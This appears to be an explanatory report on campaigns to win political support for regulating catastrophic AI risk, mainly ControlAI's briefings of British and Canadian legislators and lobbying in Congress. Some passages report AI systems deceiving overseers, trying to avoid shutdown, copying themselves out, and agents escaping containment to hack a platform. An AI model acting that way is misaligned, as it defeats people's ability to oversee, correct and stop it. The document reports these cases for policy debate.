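# Building political and security-community support for action on catastrophic AI risk

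## Who is trying to persuade whom

Since about 2022, a network of advocacy groups, research institutes and philanthropists has tried to persuade governments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause catastrophes, including human extinction. Much of this work happens in Washington and London. Advocates meet privately with legislators and their staff, gather signatures from scientists, draft bills, commission polls and help specialists get government jobs. They compete for attention with other causes and with technology companies that employ hundreds of lobbyists.

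### Misuse, loss of control and superintelligence

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, the collapse of society or human extinction. One of the two main routes that advocates describe is misuse, in which a person intends the harm and an AI system supplies the ability they lacked. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual example, in which someone bypasses the safeguards of a publicly released model and uses it to develop a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

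Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Bengio and colleagues apply the term only when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. It can happen without anyone meaning harm. Wasil and colleagues imagine a company that, under competitive pressure, hands much of its AI research to an AI system. The system speeds up the research that improves it, and its abilities grow faster than the engineers' understanding of them. Evaluators find that it can almost deceive the scientists who oversee it and may soon be able to copy itself to an outside data centre. It mostly behaves like a helpful assistant, but the evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying. The company carries on because a less careful rival might otherwise get there first.

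Experts disagree about whether anything like this will happen. Some expect that AI systems will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time; others think human extinction is plausible. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough to permit loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models (Reuters, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026). People could still intervene, so the episode does not meet the definition. But researchers had seen most earlier warning signs in the laboratory, and this one happened outside it.

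Some analysts add a third route. Omaar (2023), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, described to a group of US senators a "structural" disruption in which an AI system that could assess a nuclear power's ability to retaliate might upset the balance of deterrence and make war more likely, without being misused or malfunctioning.

Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A single system would have to outdo the best virologists, programmers, mathematicians and political strategists at their own work, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify. Definitions vary slightly. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) requires a system to beat all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The concept matters politically because AI can be misused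 without being superintelligent. An advocate worried about bioweapons can ask for safeguards on models already on sale, whereas one worried about superintelligence may ask governments to forbid anyone to build it.

### The advocates and their money

The most direct method is the briefing, a private meeting in which an advocate explains the risk to a legislator, staff member or official. ControlAI, a non-profit active in Britain and Canada, specialises in briefings. They typically last 45 minutes, usually involve two of its team members, and lead up to an "ask", a specific request such as signing a public statement or sponsoring a bill. By its own count, ControlAI briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year. The Center for AI Policy, which has since closed, lobbied congressional offices in Washington for binding safety rules.

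Other groups combine research or public statements with lobbying. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco does research, advocacy and field-building, which means creating a profession through funding, training and jobs. US tax law limits how much a charity may lobby, so a sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, does the lobbying. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It is best known for open letters but also runs polls and advertising campaigns. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

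The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley turned to politics after some two decades of technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that reading the book convinced Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, of the danger.

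Policy institutes work less directly with individual politicians. They publish analyses and propose specific measures. Wasil and colleagues, for example, recommend auditors inside AI companies, a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and regular drills. Not all institutes share the advocates' alarm. Omaar compared talk of "God-like AI" to the old fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She still suggested to the senators an institute that would watch for signs of human-level AI and prepare a response, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life.

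The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until 18 November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has supported AI safety since 2015. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, using public grant records, estimates that it gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, compared with $60 million from the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy. Both figures are rough and cover the whole field, including technical research, so they don't show how much was spent on persuading politicians. Forbes India's *Change agents* does list policy advocacy and lobbying among the couple's AI grants. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, in 2021. The couple moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit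 vehicle in early 2025, and Tuna said they did so partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, a critic who wants the cause to succeed, describes the Washington campaign for action on catastrophic AI risk as a handful of organisations with much the same ideas about tactics. Industry lobbyists outnumber them. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to an American advocate who writes as Mass_Driver, though many of them presumably work on tax, competition or procurement.

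### The people they want to reach

Legislators can vote, sponsor bills, propose amendments, question ministers and lend their names to a campaign, but few can change the law alone. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that ControlAI had drafted, but he acted as an individual member, not for the government. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them too little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

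Lack of time also limits legislators' attention. Leticia García Martínez, who met parliamentarians as a ControlAI policy adviser, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that British MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. Between 80 and 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Offices in Washington have more staff, but Mass_Driver, whom García Martínez quotes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, found similar gaps there. In April 2025 the director of one congressional district office asked him for material to help explain what a data centre is. These are impressions from people who were looking for gaps in lawmakers' knowledge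 to fill, and they date from before the summer of 2026. By that autumn, Zvi Mowshowitz writes, lawmakers were seeking the meetings themselves, although the pollster David Shor still ranked AI 22nd among 39 issues by importance to voters.

A staffer works for a legislator or committee, researching issues, drafting text and filtering what the legislator sees. Staffers don't vote, but if the staffer responsible for an issue finds a proposal confusing or unserious, the legislator may never see it. One staffer often covers technology along with several unrelated subjects.

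Committee chairs have more procedural power than anyone in Congress except the party leaders. They decide which bills get a hearing and which go to markup, the session in which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills die because no chair takes them up. Chairs have limited meeting days, and their colleagues want time for their own bills. Chairs must also respect other committees' jurisdictions, and AI falls partly under the commerce, science, judiciary and armed services committees.

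Defence and intelligence officials assess threats, decide what their agencies monitor and buy, and prepare the warnings that presidents and ministers read, but they do not make laws. They focus on threats already on their lists, and Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US government's National Preparedness Report contained nothing on AI-related risk. Wasil and colleagues also constructed a scenario in which officials know that an AI system might escape control but rank that danger below China and the misuse of AI by hostile actors. They assumed this ranking and offer no survey of officials to support it.

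### How must-pass bills work

A must-pass bill is one that Congress enacts nearly every year and to which members attach other measures. The usual example is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and authorises military spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades.

The armed services committee in each chamber writes its own version of the annual defense authorization bill. Members can offer amendments in committee and again when the full House or Senate takes up the bill. Negotiators from the two chambers then agree on a single text, which each chamber votes on as a whole and the president must sign or veto in full. A page or two on AI can therefore become law without a separate final vote. A free-standing AI bill would need its own committee and floor time and, in the Senate, usually sixty votes to end debate.

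Committee leaders can keep an amendment out of the bill or drop it in the closing negotiations, which take place largely out of public view. A provision with some link to defence stands a better chance, so advocates have a practical reason to describe AI risk as a security matter. Companies that want Congress to override state AI laws can use the same route. Britain has no close equivalent, because an amendment there must fall within the scope of the bill it amends. The nearest option is an amendment to a government bill, and *How Effective Is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach* lists one cross-party attempt in the Commons among the events that followed ControlAI's briefings.

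### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority", to rank with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Two months earlier, Elon Musk and many others had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The May statement did not call for a pause, a regulator or a deadline, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

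Hundreds of people signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the California Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, professors at Chinese universities and a former head of disarmament at the United Nations. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and no leader of Meta signed. The statement's preamble explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts were worried.

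The statement is useful in a meeting because of the names on it. García Martínez says that if she opens by telling a parliamentarian that AI poses an extinction risk, the parliamentarian asks how, and she has to prove an outlandish claim on her own authority. If she instead says that leading scientists and the heads of the AI companies have called the risk a global priority, and hands over the list, the parliamentarian scans it for familiar names. They then discuss why these people are worried, and she can start explaining how developers build AI systems.

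The practice has spread well beyond her meetings. ControlAI's British campaign text begins with a paraphrase of the statement, which it attributes to "Nobel Prize winners" among others, although Hinton and Hassabis won their Nobel Prizes only in 2024. *AI Safety Briefing*, a handout for meetings with members of Congress, has the statement directly below its opening summary. The accompanying *Cheat Sheet*, part of a training programme for volunteer lobbyists, includes the number of signatories, given as more than 695, in a short list of facts to mention.

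Sceptics suspected from the first day that the warning was a sales pitch, because a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is powerful. The Los Angeles Times asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy (*Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology*, 2023). García Martínez calls the concern fair but replies that many signatories had no product to sell, and that Hinton left Google in order to speak freely. He adds that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to issue warnings. These replies address motive but leave open whether the signatories are right, and the statement itself gives neither a probability nor a mechanism. A legislator who reads the list learns that eminent people are worried, but not how many equally eminent colleagues think the worry is misplaced.

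### Chronology, 2022 to 2026

The dates for the bills and the employees' letter of July 2026 come from *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account of the movement in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper.

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: Elon Musk and others sign an open letter seeking a pause in AI development.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk.
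- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- 6 December 2023: US senators hold a forum on "doomsday scenarios".
- November 2024: ControlAI begins systematic briefings of UK parliamentarians.
- January 2025: Bengio and colleagues publish the first International AI Safety Report.
- February 2025: Britain declines to support the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit.
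- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute launches its statement on superintelligence.
- 18 November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- January 2026: The House of Lords debates an international moratorium on superintelligence.
- 9 February 2026: The Future of Life Institute announces a nationwide US campaign for AI regulation.
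- 5 May 2026: ControlAI reports 125 signatories in British legislatures.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face.
- 23 July 2026: Ted Lieu introduces the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte an amended FRONTIER Act.
- 28 July 2026: About 1,300 employees of AI companies sign a letter calling for a slowdown in automated AI development.
- September 2026: Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigns in protest, and six technology executives sign a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump.

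## Briefing parliamentarians one at a time in Britain and Canada

ControlAI tries to meet as many members of a legislature as it can, tell each one openly that AI may cause human extinction, and ask for a public signature. It began in Britain at the end of 2024 with about three people briefing politicians and no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez, one of them, has described the early meetings in unusual detail. Most of the later figures come from ControlAI or from volunteers who work with it.

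### From cold email to signature

At first García Martínez looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she began emailing others who had shown none. More of them agreed to meet than she expected, which she thinks was because they and their staff had little time to research the subject. When someone did not answer, she assumed her message had been lost in a full inbox and wrote again, several times if necessary. Nobody complained, and some thanked her.

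In the meeting, after showing the list of people who signed the 2023 statement, García Martínez explains how companies make AI systems, under the slogan "grown, not built". Programmers write ordinary software line by line and know broadly how it works. Developers of modern AI instead run a learning algorithm over huge amounts of data, and the resulting network has abilities that nobody wrote into it. They can learn little about why it behaves as it does by inspecting it. She quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that people may understand about 3 per cent of how these systems work. She needs this step because some listeners assume that an AI system does only what an engineer programmed it to do, which would make loss of control an ordinary bug that the company can fix.

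Next she offers evidence that AI systems sometimes deceive people in tests. Her main example is a 2024 paper by Meinke and colleagues, *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming*. She explains it with a two-minute video from Apollo Research and an article in The Times about a version of ChatGPT that tried to avoid a shutdown. She tells people who think scheming requires consciousness or malice that it requires neither, because a system can infer that its developer's intended strategy does not serve its own long-term goals. The paper's title is about what models are capable of, and a parliamentarian might reasonably ask how often they would scheme outside a test.

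She also compares AI with bridges, drugs and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate safety before the public uses them. Listeners usually accept this, though the conversation can drift to the subject of bridges. Engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear, but there is no agreed way to prove that a superintelligent system would be safe. Requiring such proof could therefore amount to a ban, which listeners who accept the comparison may not realize.

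García Martínez ends each meeting by asking for a signature on ControlAI's campaign statement. She then asks whether a colleague might be interested, and requests an introduction if she has trouble reaching that person. She keeps about four-fifths of the pitch the same and uses the rest to try new examples, preferably on staffers, who are more willing to admit that they haven't understood something.

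Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians this way. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and just under a third belonged to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She held another eight meetings with staffers alone. Most of the parliamentarians knew little about AI, so many were probably hearing the argument for the first time. One in three publicly supported the campaign, although people had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. She treats signatures as better evidence than compliments, because parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time.

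### The objections she met

García Martínez had an answer for parliamentarians who suspected company hype, but no neat reply to the many people who simply found AI unimpressive. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She jokes that a robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch, but citing concrete cases of alarming AI behaviour helped somewhat.

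Others thought that regulation was hopeless. They asked how governments could manage something as powerful as AI if they could not even get videos of suicides taken off the internet. García Martínez replied that this was a reason to act before a technology is released, because nobody can uninvent it afterwards. That is a good answer to someone who thinks it is too late, but it is less convincing to someone who doubts that the state is competent to regulate technology at all, since acting earlier would not make it more competent.

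One parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop any project that posed unacceptable risks, saying, "That is what boards are for!" The briefer suggests asking in reply whether boards always function perfectly. Most people quickly concede that they do not, but she still has to show that a regulator would fail less often.

China came up too. When a reader asked about it, García Martínez replied that racing to build a technology nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable, and that ControlAI was looking for a different approach. She did not say what Britain should do if other countries kept racing. She found that Conservative and Labour members raised much the same questions, and that a parliamentarian's background, particularly experience of regulation or technical training, made more difference than party.

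### What supporters sign and what ControlAI wants

The four-sentence statement first paraphrases the 2023 warning, then praises specialised AI for science and medicine and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems.

The promise comes from the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, which committed a Labour government to binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year later, a supporter of a ban complained in LabourList that ministers had not introduced a bill (*AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). The reference to the manifesto makes the statement easier to sign, because Labour MPs can ask the government to keep the party's promise to voters and opposition MPs can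 accuse it of breaking that promise. Signatories commit themselves to the claim about national security, but on extinction they endorse only a sentence about what experts have said.

ControlAI wants much more than the statement contains. In a reply to a reader in 2025, García Martínez set out a licensing scheme run by an independent regulator. The scheme uses computing power, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), as a measure of how capable an AI system might be. A developer would need a training licence for any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A cloud company would need a compute licence if its machines could perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second, and would have to track its hardware and check its customers' identities. A developer whose application made a licensed model more capable would need an application licence.

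The first two thresholds are far apart. A cloud company exactly at its threshold would need 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach the training threshold, even with every machine working on one model. The compute licence would therefore cover companies much too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time. This makes sense if the purpose is to find out who is using large amounts of hardware, including developers who might split their work among several providers, but it would also cover many firms that will never train such a model.

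The regulator could also prohibit particular developments, including superintelligence, AI systems that improve themselves, and systems for which nobody can make a robust safety case. García Martínez's list includes AI systems that access outside systems or networks. Ordinary commercial AI agents do this whenever they search the web, so the effect on them would depend heavily on how the regulator used the power. None of this appears in the statement, so a signature is not evidence that a parliamentarian supports the thresholds or has heard of them.

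To show that voters agreed with her, García Martínez brought polling by ControlAI and YouGov. It found that 79 per cent of the British public supported creating an AI regulator and 87 per cent supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. The poll was generally well received, although some politicians care more about polls than others. It measured whether people agreed but not how much they cared, so someone who favours an AI regulator might still vote entirely on hospitals and rent. She also brought recent newspaper articles on AI risk, which parliamentarians often asked to keep.

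### How many people the briefings persuaded

One in three of 70 is about 23 people. By January 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and gained more than 110 supporters in the UK, according to Andrea (2026), an account of the first year by the organisation's founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti. Miotti also claims that about one in two UK lawmakers go on to support the campaign after a briefing.

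ControlAI says it briefed about 150 lawmakers in Britain, which matches the total of 200 minus the roughly 50 people it had briefed in Canada and Germany by that January. The 110 UK supporters equal 73 per cent of that 150, well above the claimed one in two, because some supporters signed without first having a briefing. Dividing 110 by 200 gives 55 per cent, which seems to confirm the claim only because the 200 includes lawmakers in other countries, who could not have become UK supporters.

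*How Effective Is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach* gives the clearest account of how the campaign's results are counted. The authors disclose that co-author lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI commented on the draft. They counted 125 signatories and more than 160 meetings in the UK by 5 May 2026. They put the conversion rate at 48.5 per cent, counting only politicians who did not support the campaign before meeting ControlAI. People who signed by email, or in the room before the meeting began, do not count as conversions.

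If each of 160 meetings was with a different politician who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5 per cent would yield about 78 supporters, and the other 47 or so of the 125 must have signed in some other way. The authors attribute between five and ten signatures to emails from constituents, which leaves most of the 47 unexplained. Some may have signed because a colleague asked them to, an indirect result of the briefings. Others may have already agreed with the statement.

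| Date | Briefings counted | Where | UK supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | over 70 parliamentarians | UK | about 23 (one in three) |
| January 2026 | over 200 parliamentarians | UK and other countries | over 110 |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers | UK and other countries | over 110 |
| 5 May 2026 | over 160 meetings | UK | 125 |

The rate rose from one in three to nearly one in two within a year. García Martínez and her colleagues may have become better at briefing. Signing a list also becomes safer as it grows, particularly when it includes a former defence secretary and a former AI minister, and AI was in the news more often. The two rates may not measure the same thing, because García Martínez does not say whether she left out people who already supported the campaign.

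Even an accurate conversion rate would not show how many minds ControlAI changed. Parliamentarians choose whether to accept a meeting, and neither García Martínez nor lgonza reports how many ignored the emails. Suppose that a tenth of the roughly 1,400 members of the Commons and Lords, or 140 people, already favoured binding rules on AI and would have signed the statement if anyone had sent it to them. If they were also the most likely to agree to a 45-minute meeting, half the meetings could end in a signature without ControlAI changing anyone's mind. García Martínez found that most people she met knew little about AI, so it's unlikely that all her supporters had settled views beforehand, but they could still have been inclined to regulate technology companies.

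A comparison group would help measure ControlAI's effect. ControlAI could have put parliamentarians in random order, written to half of them first, and checked whether that half became more likely to speak about AI risk than the half still waiting, as researchers do in experiments on lobbying. Instead it approached everyone it could as fast as it could, which was sensible for a campaign but makes its effect hard to measure. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that some signatories might have reached similar views anyway. They still conclude that ControlAI was the major contributor, because no country other than the UK has had so many legislators publicly acknowledge extinction risk. That is reasonable evidence that ControlAI organised the signatures, but weaker evidence that it changed beliefs, since legislators elsewhere may have held the same views without having a statement to sign.

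The paper also compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and ranks it among the fastest. ControlAI gained about 94 parliamentarians a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on leaving the European Union, gained 87 in its first year with the help of political insiders and a sympathetic press. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 a year. But all 87 supporters of the People's Pledge were MPs, while only 93 of ControlAI's 125 sat at Westminster, divided almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. ControlAI had therefore recruited some 46 MPs, about 7 per cent of the Commons, in sixteen months. That is about 35 a year, less than half the rate of the People's Pledge and about the same as Zero Hour, which has 192 MPs after five and a half years, though ControlAI started with a less familiar subject than either.

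### Canada

In Canada, a single ControlAI employee does the briefing. lgonza and the co-author report 89 lawmakers briefed in about six months and 100 in about nine. The pace may have slowed after the most willing lawmakers had said yes, although both figures are approximate. Andrea reports that the briefings led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Miotti and a ControlAI colleague testified, as did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and the AI researchers Connor Leahy and David Krueger.

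Getting a committee to hear witnesses is harder than getting a signature, because it takes up the time of several members, not all of them sympathetic. The claim that the briefings led to the hearings comes from ControlAI itself. The witnesses Miotti names are from ControlAI or hold similar views, which suggests that ControlAI had some influence over who spoke, or at least that the committee was open to its allies. ControlAI has since started a Canadian campaign to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI's published rate of one in two applies only to the UK.

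### Debates, an amendment and a bill

The campaign's influence is easier to trace in the British Parliament, because speakers there acknowledge help. On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a Lords debate on whether advanced AI would remain safe and controllable. In his question, he quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, about AI systems that might evade human oversight. He thanked ControlAI for supporting him "in preparing this speech", according to Westminster Brief's transcript.

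Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligence. He too thanked ControlAI, as did Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. The transcript, republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), shows wide disagreement among a sympathetic audience. Ten members spoke before the minister replied, and about half of them wanted a moratorium or prohibition. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term because President Trump would stand in the way. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party), called it unenforceable and preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on making safety tests compulsory.

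The Conservative spokesman, Lord Markham, raised the question García Martínez had not answered. He argued that North Korea had obtained nuclear weapons even though they need huge and visible facilities. AI would be easier to hide, he said, so a one-sided moratorium would restrain the West while hostile states or terrorists carried on. Hunt had already answered part of this by noting that countries reached nuclear and chemical weapons agreements in equally tense periods. But those agreements depended on there being something to inspect. Whether governments could detect a secret attempt to build superintelligence is a technical question, and each peer had only four minutes to speak. The short debate ended without a vote.

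On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened lives, national security or essential infrastructure. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, and that operators could challenge an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs backed the amendment, including the former science minister George Freeman. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had spoken for a prohibition in January, proposed a similar measure in the Lords in September (TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*).

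The most ambitious measure is ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate artificial superintelligence in the UK, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban. The bill's definition of superintelligence, quoted by Pinsent Masons, is an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities.

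The definition is not based on intelligence or computing power, so a developer could not escape the law by finding a way to train the same system with fewer calculations. But a company can count FLOP before it starts training, while it may not know whether a system could defeat human authorities until the system exists. By then a ban on development would have failed. The bill deals with this by allowing the government to monitor and restrict "precursors", which Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes as resources or inputs that could help someone develop superintelligence. In practice, most of the regulation would apply to these precursors. The definition might also cover a specialised hacking system that could disable a government agency, even if it could do nothing else.

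Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 former ministers signed, along with Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. In May, 93 members of the two houses had signed ControlAI's statement. The letter asks for an outright ban and drew fewer signatures, which suggests that some supporters of binding regulation do not want to go that far, although others may just not have seen the letter in time.

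The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November 2026. Lawyers writing on Mondaq doubted that it would get much further (*AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). ControlAI's supporters did get time for a debate that month. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed the statement, was to open it (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

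### What the government did

In December 2025, when signatories passed 100, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied that AI was already regulated (City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lag*). In the January debate the minister, Baroness Lloyd, said that existing regulators supervise most AI at the point of use, so that a hospital regulator, for example, would deal with AI in hospitals. She described the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and said that she could not speculate about further legislation. She did not address Clement-Jones's objection, made minutes earlier, that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator.

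When asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed to a planned "regulation for growth" bill (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In September the government told journalists that Sobel's bill was not the right approach, and it rejected the kill switch.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then claimed at the Labour Party conference that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owner, and developers can avoid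 infringement by obtaining licences. Narayan's other reason would no longer hold once companies built enough data centres, which the government was encouraging them to do.

ControlAI briefed the Prime Minister's office and presented a draft bill there, but it mostly talked to people who could not decide government policy, while the AI industry concentrated on those who could. lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 ministerial meetings between AI companies or their allies and the government from late 2024 to the end of 2025, against about one for ControlAI. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies, and nobody publishes a comparable record of meetings with backbenchers. Still, the difference helps explain why the campaign collected more than a hundred signatures without obtaining the regulation it asked for.

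The government's tone changed on 30 November 2026, when Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, that AI had reached a "tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands. The guardrails do not include a ban on superintelligence or a licensing scheme.

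In giving his reasons, Burnham read out parts of a letter he had received that weekend from the AI Security Institute, whose experts believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. He also credited Narayan with improving understanding in government, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He did not give the parliamentary campaign as a reason. Sobel had asked in July for AI safety to be part of the G20 presidency, and the 70 parliamentarians had repeated the request in September, a few weeks before Burnham first promised to put AI "centre stage" there. They may have helped bring the idea to his attention. But between Sobel's article and the hearing, AI agents had attacked government bodies in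 three countries and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, so Burnham had plenty of other reasons to raise the subject.

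## Lobbying the United States Congress through its staff

ControlAI's British briefers mostly met parliamentarians in person, whereas in Washington an advocate is more likely to meet an aide.

### From a junior aide to the defence bill

A chief of staff heads a congressional office, and a legislative director runs its policy work. Below them are legislative assistants, then legislative correspondents, who mostly answer constituents' letters. Interns and fellows usually rank lowest, but an office may rely heavily on a fellow who is its only expert on a subject. Outside foundations pay for some of these fellows.

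A proposal about AI normally reaches an assistant or correspondent first. An aide who likes it recommends it to the legislative director, who considers how well it suits the member's priorities and where opposition would come from. If the member agrees to sponsor it, Congress's own lawyers help the office write the legal text. The office then looks for co-sponsors and asks the committee with jurisdiction to take up the bill. If the committee ignores the bill, the office may turn the text into an amendment to a must-pass bill.

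Many proposals get no further than the first aide. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, has estimated how much attention each one receives. In his example, an aide who works 3,000 hours a year on six areas of policy has 500 hours for technology. If technology includes 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if there are 25 proposals on AI, each gets one hour. Allowing for interruptions, he arrives at 20 or 30 minutes a year. The inputs are guesses, and a real aide would drop most proposals at once and spend longer on a few, but an advocate clearly can't count on an aide to read a 50-page paper.

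Austin Carson, founder of the non-profit SeedAI, needed three annual attempts to get one AI provision into the defence authorisation act. He wanted the military to study what could go wrong when several language models interact and advise commanders while an enemy tries to interfere with the models. In *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government*, Carson traces the idea to 2017, when he ran another think tank. He thinks a proposal has to be as narrow as "a rifle shot". Many AI bills instead start from a general wish for some department to look after AI.

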